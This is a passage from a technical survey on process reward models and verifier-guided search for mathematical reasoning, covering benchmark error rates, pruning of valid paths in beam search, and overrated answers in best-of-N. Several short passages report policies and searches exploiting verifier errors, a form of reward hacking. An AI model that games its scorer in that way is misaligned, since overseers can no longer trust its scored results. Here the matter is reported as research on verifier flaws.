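so partial solutions that look worse get more weight. Suppose the estimates for a three-step solution are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 0.2, the combined estimate is 0.87, close to the highest of the three. With α = 1, it is 0.52, because the two clean beginnings count for more. Using the highest estimate alone would match the principle exactly, but in early experiments it made the model ignore every step except the last, since the last partial solution contains all the others.

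Jia and colleagues trained this model on the Math-Shepherd solutions with the step labels removed. It reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 38.1 for the next-best method they compared and 27.8 for a model trained on the original rollout labels. They tuned α on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which has human step labels, but not on the other three parts.

This is still far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got with human labels. One reason is that a right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning. In a separate experiment on PRM800K, Jia and colleagues gave the model human labels for whether each solution contained an error anywhere. With a suitable α, it almost matched a model trained on all the step labels. This suggests that finding the faulty step is less of an obstacle than the noise in final answers, although the experiment also used a different base model.

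Process reward models trained without a completer still depend on what a policy can finish. Jia and colleagues prove that their method can learn the true labels if there is a limit on how many times more often any error-free beginning appears in failed solutions than in successful ones. An error-free beginning that the policy finishes correctly 5% of the time appears in 19 failures for every success. If the policy never finishes it correctly, there is no such limit, so the proof doesn't apply and the model has no evidence to distinguish that beginning from a wrong one.

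### Error rates on newer and harder tests

The 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM, which Zhang, Jiao and colleagues introduced in November 2026, scores 75.8 on ProcessBench. On Omni-MATH, the part of the benchmark with the hardest problems, it locates 72.5% of first errors and accepts 78.3% of correct solutions, so it wrongly flags a step in more than a fifth of them. The 72-billion-parameter model with consensus filtering scores slightly higher overall, at 78.3.

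General reasoning models can do much better. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when used as a judge. But a search may have to score dozens of candidates at every step, which makes a small PRM attractive even if it is less accurate.

*Hard2Verify* shows that a PRM that scores well on ProcessBench can do much worse on harder problems. Pandit and colleagues collected proofs and solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems, and had human experts label all 1,860 steps. The 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 37.3 at locating the first error, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. GPT-5 scored 69.7 as a judge. Part of the drop comes from stricter labelling, because the experts also marked insufficiently justified steps as wrong.

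The weaker language models used as judges accepted almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B's reported averages imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound steps and 90% of the wrong ones, although it had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, higher than the PRM trained on human labels.

*LSR-Ben* extends the tests to science and logic, with 3,595 solutions in nine areas. Sun and colleagues found that both PRMs and general models were markedly worse at finding errors in these areas than in mathematics. Most of the PRMs they tested had been trained only on mathematical solutions. PRMs tended to overlook errors, while general models reported too many. That is the opposite of how the weaker judges behaved in *Hard2Verify*, so whether a judge is too strict or too lenient seems to depend on the material as well as the model.

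### Which errors follow a pattern?

PRMs often miss errors in solutions that end with the right answer. Zhang and colleagues selected 521 solutions with such errors from ProcessBench. A PRM from the Math-Shepherd project located the error in 13.9% of them, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, and the PRM trained on PRM800K did so in 38.2%. The two models trained with consensus filtering located it in 53.9% and 58.1%. Rollout labels would produce this weakness, because they mark a wrong step as correct if the completer can still reach the right answer from it. But the PRM trained on PRM800K, which has human labels, shows the same weakness, so rollouts can't be the only cause.

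PRMs are also poor at noticing steps that are true but don't advance the solution. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 49.1 out of 100 on redundant steps and 55.0 on circular reasoning, but averaged 71.0 on the categories that test whether steps are accurate and consistent. A PRM that judges each statement separately could easily accept a line that repeats an earlier one or assumes what it is supposed to prove.

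Fluent but unsupported steps are a related problem. Pandit and colleagues read the output of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong judge, and found that it repeatedly accepted claims that lacked enough justification. It passed a proof in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only a single input, and another in which Claude Sonnet 4 split the argument into cases and left one out. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) found that two families of PRMs gave reworded solutions nearly the same scores as the originals, but detected broken logic inconsistently.

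The evidence about late steps is more mixed. For at least four PRMs Zhang and colleagues tested, including the Math-Shepherd PRM, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. These models' scores apparently depend heavily on the final answer, which isn't available when a search chooses an early step. However, this doesn't show whether the models detect late errors better or worse than early ones, and the benchmark averages don't separate the two.

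Some steps can be judged properly only in light of later ones. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that without access to later steps, a PRM located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. With access to them, it misplaced the error in 15.7% of cases. They attribute much of this to detours that look like mistakes until the solution uses them. But in a step-by-step search the later steps don't exist yet, so GPRM needs the policy to finish each candidate before scoring it. As in lookahead search, a poor continuation could then lower the score of a sound step.

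PRMs may be biased against unusual methods. This would be their most important error pattern for blind spots, but it is still a conjecture. Rollout labels score a step by whether a completer can reach the correct answer from it, so they would underrate unusual methods if the completer is worse at finishing them than common ones. A PRM trained on these labels may still not have the bias, since it may learn from similar steps elsewhere that a method is sound. PRMBench includes a test with several correct solutions to the same problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 99.7 on it. This is some evidence that the model doesn't reject alternative methods outright, though a model that accepts nearly everything would also pass. The score is only weak evidence about which of two accepted methods the model would rate higher.

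### Does the bias change which step wins?

An error that lowers the score of every possible next step equally doesn't change which step the search chooses, as with biased rollouts in games. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point about PRMs and train on pairs for that reason.

The bias is most likely to cancel when the candidates are similar. If eight candidates are all ways of setting up the quadratic, the completer will have about the same difficulty with each, and the clearest one may still get the highest score. But if the completer was trained only on the quadratic, we can't expect the bias to cancel between the quadratic and the identity.

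For the sound step with a 5% success rate and the false one with 40%, the eight-rollout rule gives the false step the better label 65% of the time. The two get the same label 34% of the time, and the sound step gets the better label less than 1% of the time. A PRM that learned the average label for each step would always rank the false step higher.

A PRM is sometimes right to prefer steps that are easy to finish from. If the same policy has to complete the solution and gets only one attempt, a sound step from which it succeeds 60% of the time is a better choice than one from which it succeeds 5% of the time. The preference is harmful if a stronger policy will complete the solution, if the search could find the rare good continuation by trying many, or if the PRM applies the preference to a problem where only the harder method works. It is also harmful if the easy path reaches the right answer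 through wrong reasoning and the reasoning matters, as in a proof.

Some direct evidence suggests that ranking matters more than accuracy. In its experiments with exact step checks, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* found that a verifier's selection error, measured before training, predicted whether a policy trained against the verifier would learn to exploit it, but the verifier's accuracy did not. These experiments used small models and narrow tasks, and they concern training rather than search.

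Correctly ranking the next steps within each partial solution is also not enough for beam search, which compares candidates from different partial solutions. Suppose one partial solution contains an error that the PRM missed, and its two next steps score 0.9 and 0.8. Another is sound but unusual, and its next steps score 0.6 and 0.5. Even if the PRM has ranked each pair correctly, a beam that keeps two candidates will keep both from the solution with the error. Training on pairs that share a beginning, as PRISM does, doesn't directly correct this, because any amount added equally to both scores in a pair cancels out of the loss.

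## When does pruning remove every correct path?

Pruning is permanent, so if a beam search discards all its valid paths at any step, it can no longer reach the correct answer, however much computation it has left. The risk is greatest when few candidates are valid and the scorer ranks them below candidates that contain errors.

### One search, step by step

In this example, a beam search works on the problem about two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 20. At each step, it writes eight candidates and keeps two. The scores are invented.

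1. Seven candidates set up the quadratic t² − 10t + 20 = 0, and one states the identity for the sum of two cubes. The best two quadratics score 0.93 and 0.91, and the identity scores 0.62. The search drops the identity. This is a false negative, but it does no harm yet because both survivors are valid paths.
2. The policy writes four continuations of each survivor. The search keeps two that correctly give the roots as 5 + √5 and 5 − √5.
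3. Now the policy has to cube the roots. Six candidates cube each term separately and get 125 + 5√5 and 125 − 5√5, which is wrong. Two multiply out the brackets and correctly get 200 + 80√5 and 200 − 80√5. The best of the short, wrong lines score 0.88 and 0.86, while the longer, correct ones score 0.81 and 0.79. The search keeps two wrong lines.
4. Both survivors add up the cubes and answer 250 instead of 400.

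The policy generated the correct expansion twice, so this is a selection failure. A beam of three would have kept one of the correct expansions. Using the identity would have avoided cubing the roots, but the search had dropped it two steps earlier, when other valid paths remained.

Margins can be just as small in real searches. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) logged a search on a high-school biology question that rejected the path with the correct answer by 0.009. However, both leading paths already contained an answer, so this was closer to choosing a final answer than to pruning.

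### How small risks add up

Suppose that at each selection stage, a search that still has valid paths among its candidates has a 5% chance of dropping them all. The chance that it still has one is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, after 15 stages and 21% after 30. To keep a valid path through 15 stages 90% of the time, the risk per stage could be no more than about 0.7%.

Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a bound of this form in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. Their version also accounts for the risk that the policy proposes no valid continuation.

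If the 5% risk is pure chance, at least one of five runs will end with a valid path about 96% of the time. If it comes from a blind spot that makes the scorer drop the valid paths on the same 54% of problems every time, five runs do no better than one.

In beam search, a false negative can prune the last valid path, and the search cannot replace it. Agrawal and colleagues argue that false negatives mainly slow a search down, while false positives mislead it. Their argument is reasonable for best-of-N, the case they analyse mathematically, because a later sample can replace a rejected one.

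A wider beam helps because more wrong candidates have to outscore the valid ones to push them all out. Joo and Klabjan conclude that widening the beam reduces the problem without removing it. How much it helps depends on how badly the scorer underrates the valid path. If only one candidate is valid and the search always keeps the best eighth of its candidates, the valid one survives only if it scores in the top eighth, however wide the beam is.

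| Chance that each wrong candidate outscores the valid one | Valid path lost, keeping 1 of 8 | Valid path lost, keeping 8 of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 79% | 95% |

In the first row, the valid path usually ranks near the top, and the wider search almost never prunes it. In the second, about a fifth of the wrong candidates outscore the valid path. That is more than the search can keep, so the wider search prunes the valid path more reliably. A larger pool would normally contain more valid paths, but if they all use the same underrated method, they may all be pruned.

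### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues tested beam search at different widths in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to write solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, then trained verifiers from the same models. They trained the outcome value models on 50 sampled solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 100 to each MATH problem, and the process reward models (PRMs) on the Math-Shepherd step labels.

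The beam search generated eight candidates for every path it kept. Yu and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions, for example 32 solutions from the search against 32 independent samples. They measured coverage and averaged the results over three runs.

The table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. MATH problems range from level 1, the easiest, to level 5.

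| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
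| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search beat repeated sampling in every comparison with one solution but lost in all of them with 32. Its coverage grew with beam width, but more slowly than that of repeated sampling. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook value-guided search at just four solutions. The losses with 32 solutions were smaller on the easier GSM8K problems, at about 10 points for the value models and 5 for the PRMs.

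For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left one level out of the training data. With the value model, the loss at 32 solutions grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points on level 4 and from 23.9 to 32.8 on level 5. With the PRM, it grew by only 1 to 2 points. Neither the policy nor the verifier had trained on the missing level, so the verifier may not be the only cause of the larger losses.

The PRMs did much worse than the value models on MATH. Yu and colleagues suspect this is partly because the Math-Shepherd data is noisy and lacks some labels. They didn't test whether larger verifiers or more training data would reduce the losses.

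### How many failures came from selection?

Yu and colleagues investigated whether the policy or the verifier was responsible when a search failed. They examined searches that used the value model, generated 64 candidates per step and kept eight. They ran 4 rollouts from every candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a candidate valid if any rollout reached the right answer.

Selection caused 77% to 89% of the failures, with the lowest share for Mistral on MATH and the highest for DeepSeekMath on GSM8K. It caused 84% when the training data lacked level 4 and 81% when the data lacked level 5. Selection failed most often at stages where valid paths made up only a small share of the candidates.

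These percentages depend on the rollouts, which can be wrong in both directions, as they can when used to label steps for a PRM. Some sound but difficult steps would count as invalid, which would hide some selection failures. But 16 rollouts from each of 64 candidates make 1,024 attempts per stage. If dead ends reached the right answer by luck once in 1,000 attempts, most stages with no sound candidate would appear to have a valid path, and discarding it would be counted as a verifier error.

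Even perfect selection would leave 77 to 89% of the failed problems unsolved. After a path survives one stage, the policy must still write a valid next step, and on a hard problem it may not.

A simpler test by Yu and colleagues, which sampled up to 256 candidates for the first step only, supports the main conclusion. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid path, but the verifiers' success at keeping a valid path rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Keeping 16 candidates narrowed the gap between the verifiers and perfect selection, but a significant part of it remained.

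### Trusting the verifier less

Yu and colleagues tried two simple remedies on the selection stages of these searches, using DeepSeekMath. One was to choose which candidates to keep at random, favoring those with higher scores. The other was to finish each candidate once and have the same verifier score the finished solution. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the search kept a valid path when it had one.

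| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4 absent from training | Level 5 absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Half original score, half finished-solution score | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Finished-solution score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

At the temperature of 10 used in the second row, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 11% more likely to survive than one with a score of 0, so the choice is almost random. Yet on MATH, this near-random selection kept a valid path more often than the verifier's top eight did. A likely reason is that the top eight often resemble each other and share a mistake, while a random eight are more varied. If a quarter of the candidates are valid, a random eight will miss them all only 10% of the time.

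However, the measure gives full credit for keeping one valid path, even if the usual rule would have kept six, and it doesn't show whether the whole search would solve more problems. A search that chose at random at every stage would be little more than a form of repeated sampling that uses more compute.

### When the system has to give one answer

Coverage is the right measure when something outside the system, such as a program that checks formal proofs, can identify a correct solution. Otherwise, the system has to choose an answer itself. Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chosen answer on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and the 7B PRM made for it, which was trained with consensus filtering.

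| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 8 samples correct (pass@8) | 79.8% | 82 million |
| Best-of-8, by the PRM's last score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Beam search, keeping 1 of 6 candidates | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Beam search, keeping 1 of 20 candidates | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, keeping 4 of 24 candidates | 71.9% | 210 million |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 million |

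No search method beat best-of-8, and MCTS generated about 11 times as many tokens. Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 while keeping only one more than tripled the compute without improving accuracy, much as in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

The average for MCTS is misleading, though, because of one set of multiple-choice science and technology questions, on which it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. Cinquin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods, so MCTS seems to have done about as well while using much more compute.

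Pruning also does not cause the 7-point difference between pass@8 and best-of-8. Best-of-8 completes all eight solutions, so in those cases it generated a correct answer but selected an incorrect one.

The PRM's scores for unfinished solutions provide more direct evidence. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also weaker on problems unlike the PRM's training problems. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM is a poor guide to early steps.

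The conclusion is plausible, but the correlation would decline somewhat even if the PRM judged correctness perfectly. A solution can begin soundly and fail later, so an accurate score for an early step predicts the final answer less well than an accurate score for a later step does. Whatever the cause, an early score that barely predicts success is a weak basis for pruning a path permanently. A better-trained PRM might not raise the correlation very much.

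### Equal samples and equal computation

The beam search that Yu and colleagues ran used roughly eight times as many tokens per finished solution as repeated sampling, because it generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept. Its 7-point lead on level 5 was therefore over sampling that used about an eighth of the computation. At 32 solutions, repeated sampling was 23.9 points ahead, and it could have drawn about 256 samples with the number of tokens beam search used.

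Equal computation would therefore make the coverage results look even worse for guided search. But coverage also favours repeated sampling, because independent solutions vary more than solutions that survive pruning and share their early steps. A user who needs one answer can't benefit from that variety without a good way to choose among the solutions.

Joo and Klabjan made a fairer comparison for this purpose, giving beam search and best-of-N the same number of parallel candidates and measuring the accuracy of the final answer. They tested two small policies on four mathematics benchmarks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. With 16 candidates each, of which beam search kept four, it won one of the eight comparisons, tied one and lost six. With 64 candidates each, of which it kept 16, it won four, tied one and lost three.

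So guided search did relatively better with a larger budget, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found for coverage. The wider beam probably lost fewer valid paths, and best-of-N also relied on the imperfect PRM to choose its answer. Many differences were tiny, and two benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so this is weak evidence of a trend. All four wins with 64 candidates came when Phi-3.5-mini was the policy.

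Joo and Klabjan then kept the same policies and PRM and changed only the rule for choosing survivors, to favour high-scoring candidates that differ from one another. This version was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 comparisons. On MATH problems with Phi-3.5-mini and 64 candidates, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.2%. This suggests that the ordinary beam search had been dropping useful paths.

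### Do larger models have the same problem?

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on a larger and newer model. It uses GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on competition mathematics and programming problems. The search starts up to 128 solutions, pauses every 2,048 tokens and drops the lowest-scoring quarter of those remaining. Each round removes a much smaller share than dropping seven candidates in eight, but only about 10% of the original solutions remain after eight rounds.

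The policy scores its own partial solutions, without a separate PRM. It scores them in random groups of four, and the search averages the scores from three rounds of grouping. This method was 10 points more accurate than the better of two earlier search methods on programming problems, but only matched the better one on mathematics. Scoring each partial solution three times instead of once improved accuracy by 2 to 6 points across the models and benchmarks tested, so some of the pruning errors must have been random.

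The search still fell short of pass@N. That gap comes both from pruning valid paths and from finishing correct solutions but not choosing them, so it is only an upper bound on the loss from pruning.

Buvanesh and colleagues separated random from consistent errors in the ranking of *finished* solutions. If a scorer ranks a wrong solution above a correct one with probability p, they split that probability as

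p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the scorer makes the mistake every time, p is 1 and the error is all bias. If it makes the mistake half the time, the two terms are equal. Averaging more scores reduced the variance, but the bias levelled off. They estimate by extrapolation that bias would make up 91 to 99% of the remaining error with very large amounts of computation.

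They found the same pattern with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model. When it chose among eight finished attempts at computer tasks, its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8. This test involved no pruning, but it shows that consistent ranking errors aren't limited to small models. Unfinished solutions are probably no easier to rank, although a search that drops only the worst quarter can make many ranking errors and still keep a correct path.

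None of this repeats Yu and colleagues' comparison at a larger scale. How often a strong current model would lose every valid path in a narrow beam is still unknown.

### Where guided search wins

Guided search has clear successes, most of which depend on a good scorer. Dalal and colleagues ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The scorers were a Math-Shepherd PRM and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is under the policy. The table compares a single sample with a beam of four, which chose from 16 candidates at each step.

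| Policy | PRM, single sample | PRM, beam of four | Perplexity, single sample | Perplexity, beam of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | 59.7% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | 42.4% | 38.5% |

Every policy improved with the PRM, and the weakest improved most. When perplexity was used instead, no policy improved meaningfully and two got worse. The PRM's gains of 3.4 to 8.9 points took roughly 16 times the computation of a single sample, and they were not compared with best-of-16, which might have gained as much.

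How the scorer is trained also matters. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a PRM trained on pseudo-labels guided beam search substantially worse than an outcome value model did, and its results varied more with the number of candidates. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends PRM-guided beam search for hard questions with a small sampling budget. This recommendation fits the results with one finished solution, though the lead was smaller on level 5 than on levels 2 to 4.

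REBASE, a tree search, uses a softer form of selection that gives more of the sampling budget to partial solutions with higher scores. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) reports that it has outperformed both sampling methods and MCTS.

The best theoretical argument for pruning is about long solutions. If a policy gets each step right 80% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, a complete sample succeeds about 11% of the time with 10 steps but only about 0.01% of the time with 40. The number of samples that best-of-N needs therefore grows exponentially with length. Beam search can remove mistakes as they occur, so it only has to find a good next step each time.

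He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* that a modified beam search can keep the correct solution with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the solution's length. Their search scores partial solutions by the policy's own estimated probabilities and discards very unlikely tokens. In simulations, beam search stayed accurate as solutions got longer, while best-of-N and majority voting quickly got worse.

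But the proof assumes that, at every length, the beginning of the correct solution is more probable than any other beginning of the same length. He and colleagues construct a case where this condition fails and a search that keeps one path loses the correct solution at least 75% of the time, no matter how many samples it draws. If only the identity can solve a problem, a policy that gives the identity a probability of 2% and the quadratic 98% violates the condition at the first step.

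## When does more search find wrong answers that score well?

Even when a correct solution survives pruning, the search can return a wrong one with a higher score. A larger search generates more correct solutions, but it also gives the verifier more chances to overrate a wrong one. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what kinds of solutions get the very highest scores.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

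If a scorer's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of its scores for three equally good solutions will be too high by 0.85 on average, even though no single score is biased. This example comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which named the effect, and the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes it. The overrating grows with the number of candidates, to 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It shrinks as the candidates differ more in true quality, though more slowly than the paper first reported, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction.

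The standard remedy is to pull every score towards the average. This makes the winning score more realistic, but if all the scores are equally noisy, their order doesn't change and the search picks the same answer.

The highest-scoring solution can still be the best choice even if its score is too high. Suppose that 20% of solutions are correct, that correct ones score one standard deviation higher on average, and that scoring errors follow the same bell curve for both groups. A solution that scores two standard deviations above the average wrong one is correct 53% of the time, and one that scores four above it is correct 89% of the time. Larger searches find higher-scoring solutions, so under these assumptions best-of-N keeps getting more accurate as N grows.

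Dalal and colleagues reach a less favourable result for beam search by assuming that only one candidate is correct, however many there are. If its true quality is Δ above the others and the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best of the n − 1 wrong candidates is overrated by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This exceeds Δ once n passes

1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is about 3 candidates when Δ = σ and 91 when Δ = 3σ. It is deliberately conservative, since a larger pool usually contains more correct candidates and a beam keeps several of them. With a PRM, accuracy was highest at the widest beam that Dalal and colleagues could test, so they didn't find the width at which accuracy starts to fall.

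Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N on a problem approaches the share of solutions at the very top of the score range that are correct. If one kind of wrong solution always outscores the correct ones, that share is zero, even if the verifier scores nearly everything else correctly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also explains best-of-N results by the extremes of the score distribution, and reports that large samples lower accuracy on some datasets but not others.

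### Resampling until a verifier accepts

Some verifiers only accept or reject. Suppose a generator is right 5% of the time, and its verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 475 of the 500 correct answers and 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones. A system that resamples until the verifier accepts needs 10.5 attempts on average, and half of the answers it returns are wrong.

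Let a be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted. Iyengar gives the probability of returning a correct answer within N attempts as

(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

In this example, a = 0.0475 and s = 0.095.

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is correct | System returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 32% |
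| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The ceiling is a/s, whatever the budget. A verifier that accepted only 1% of wrong answers would raise it to 83%, while one that accepted every correct answer would raise it only to 51%. With the original verifier, a generator that was right 20% of the time would also raise the ceiling to 83%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of two benchmarks, then checked them with much more thorough tests. One accepted program turned decimals into whole numbers, an error the original tests missed because they used only whole numbers. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For some models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount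 of resampling could match that accuracy.

The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts. A new attempt at the same problem is no more likely to be wrong than the last one, but the share still rises because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator solves half of the problems 50% of the time and the other half 0.5% of the time. With the verifier from the example, 13% of accepted answers are wrong after one attempt per problem, but 48% are wrong after unlimited attempts. Most easy problems get an accepted answer early, so later acceptances are mostly false positives on hard problems.

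Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computation. At higher penalties, making no attempts was sometimes best. People wrote the tests used in these experiments, which assumed that the tests never reject a correct program.

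In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed Stroebl and colleagues' data and found that GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but it measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues mainly compared the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's wrong programs can pass more often even though a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong, because it writes fewer wrong programs. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and a weak one 10%, these pass rates would make about 5% of the strong model's passing programs wrong and 12% of the weak model's.

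### Beam search against a process reward model

Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that beam search can exploit the errors of a process reward model (PRM). They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell below it at large ones.

Snell and colleagues then divided the problems into five groups by how often the policy solved them. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N in the next two groups, and no method made much progress in the hardest. They suggest that the PRM scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so more search mainly amplifies its remaining errors.

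Some of the solutions support this explanation. A few ended with repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. But beam search can also lose accuracy by pruning valid paths, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. Lookahead search did worst with the same amount of compute. Snell and colleagues also attribute this to exploitation of the PRM, but lookahead search uses part of its compute on the lookahead.

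The training data also mattered. Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, and found that even best-of-N easily exploited it. They suspect PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's, so they used rollout labels instead.

Later PRMs have given mixed results. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), search with Llama-3.1-8B improved substantially at larger budgets when it used the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math PRMs, but did worse than majority vote with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs. The same scorer can also work well in one subject and poorly in another. Iyengar picked the solution scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many verifiers, and got 86 to 93% of MATH-500 problems right, compared with about 81% using language model judges. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the same method got about 43%,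 below the 46 to 49% from a single judge call per solution.

A PRM's scores may also add little to a vote. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tested a medical PRM on 64 solutions per question and found it unreliable for choosing the best one. Using its scores to weight a majority vote improved accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 points across six comparisons, but only one of these gains was statistically significant.

### Rare errors in best-of-N

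A verifier with a small average error can still lead a large search to choose a wrong answer. Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time. The verifier scores correct solutions 0.99 and nearly all wrong ones 0, but one solution in 1,000 is wrong and scores 1. The mean squared error is only about 0.001.

| Solutions drawn | Best-of-N returns a correct one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 30 | 97% |
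| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | almost never |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this rise and fall in general. Their guarantees are useful under two conditions. The verifier's squared error, averaged over the solutions that the policy normally writes, must be small, and the policy must give good solutions a reasonable probability. Call the average squared error ε², and let C measure how hard good solutions are to find. For a policy that is right with probability p, C can be taken as 1/p. With scores from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the good solutions by at most

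C / N + √(N · ε²)

once N is large enough. The first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good solution. The second rises because it is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss really does grow at the rate of the second term. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss much below √(C · ε²), and that best-of-N sometimes misses this target even with the best choice of N.

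Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't always return the solution with the highest score. It aims to return solution y with probability

π(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β)

where π(y) is the policy's probability for the solution and r(y) is the verifier's score. The method calculates the cutoff λ from a sample so that the probabilities add up to 1. The user sets β, and a larger β limits how much a high score can raise a solution's probability. In the example above, β = 0.1 gives a cutoff of about 0.49. The overrated solutions become about five times as likely as they were under the policy, but that is still only 0.5% of the output. The other 99.5% is correct, and drawing 10,000 solutions instead of 1,000 doesn't change this.

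For any fixed β, Huang and colleagues guarantee a limit on the loss that holds however large the sample becomes. With the best β, the limit matches √(C · ε²) up to a constant. Accuracy can still fall as the sample grows if the loss started out below the limit. Choosing the best β also requires knowing C and ε, which users usually don't. The guarantee helps little against common errors. If the verifier gave a perfect score to wrong solutions that made up 40% of the policy's output, the limit in this example would exceed 1 and rule nothing out.

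Huang and colleagues measured a modest benefit from their method. They drew 8,192 solutions per problem from the small model Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and their method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though the researchers picked the best β for each comparison. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also describes the method's improvement over best-of-N as limited. Huang and colleagues suspect the improvement is small because best-of-N is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference for tasks such as judging whole proofs.

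### Random errors and shared errors

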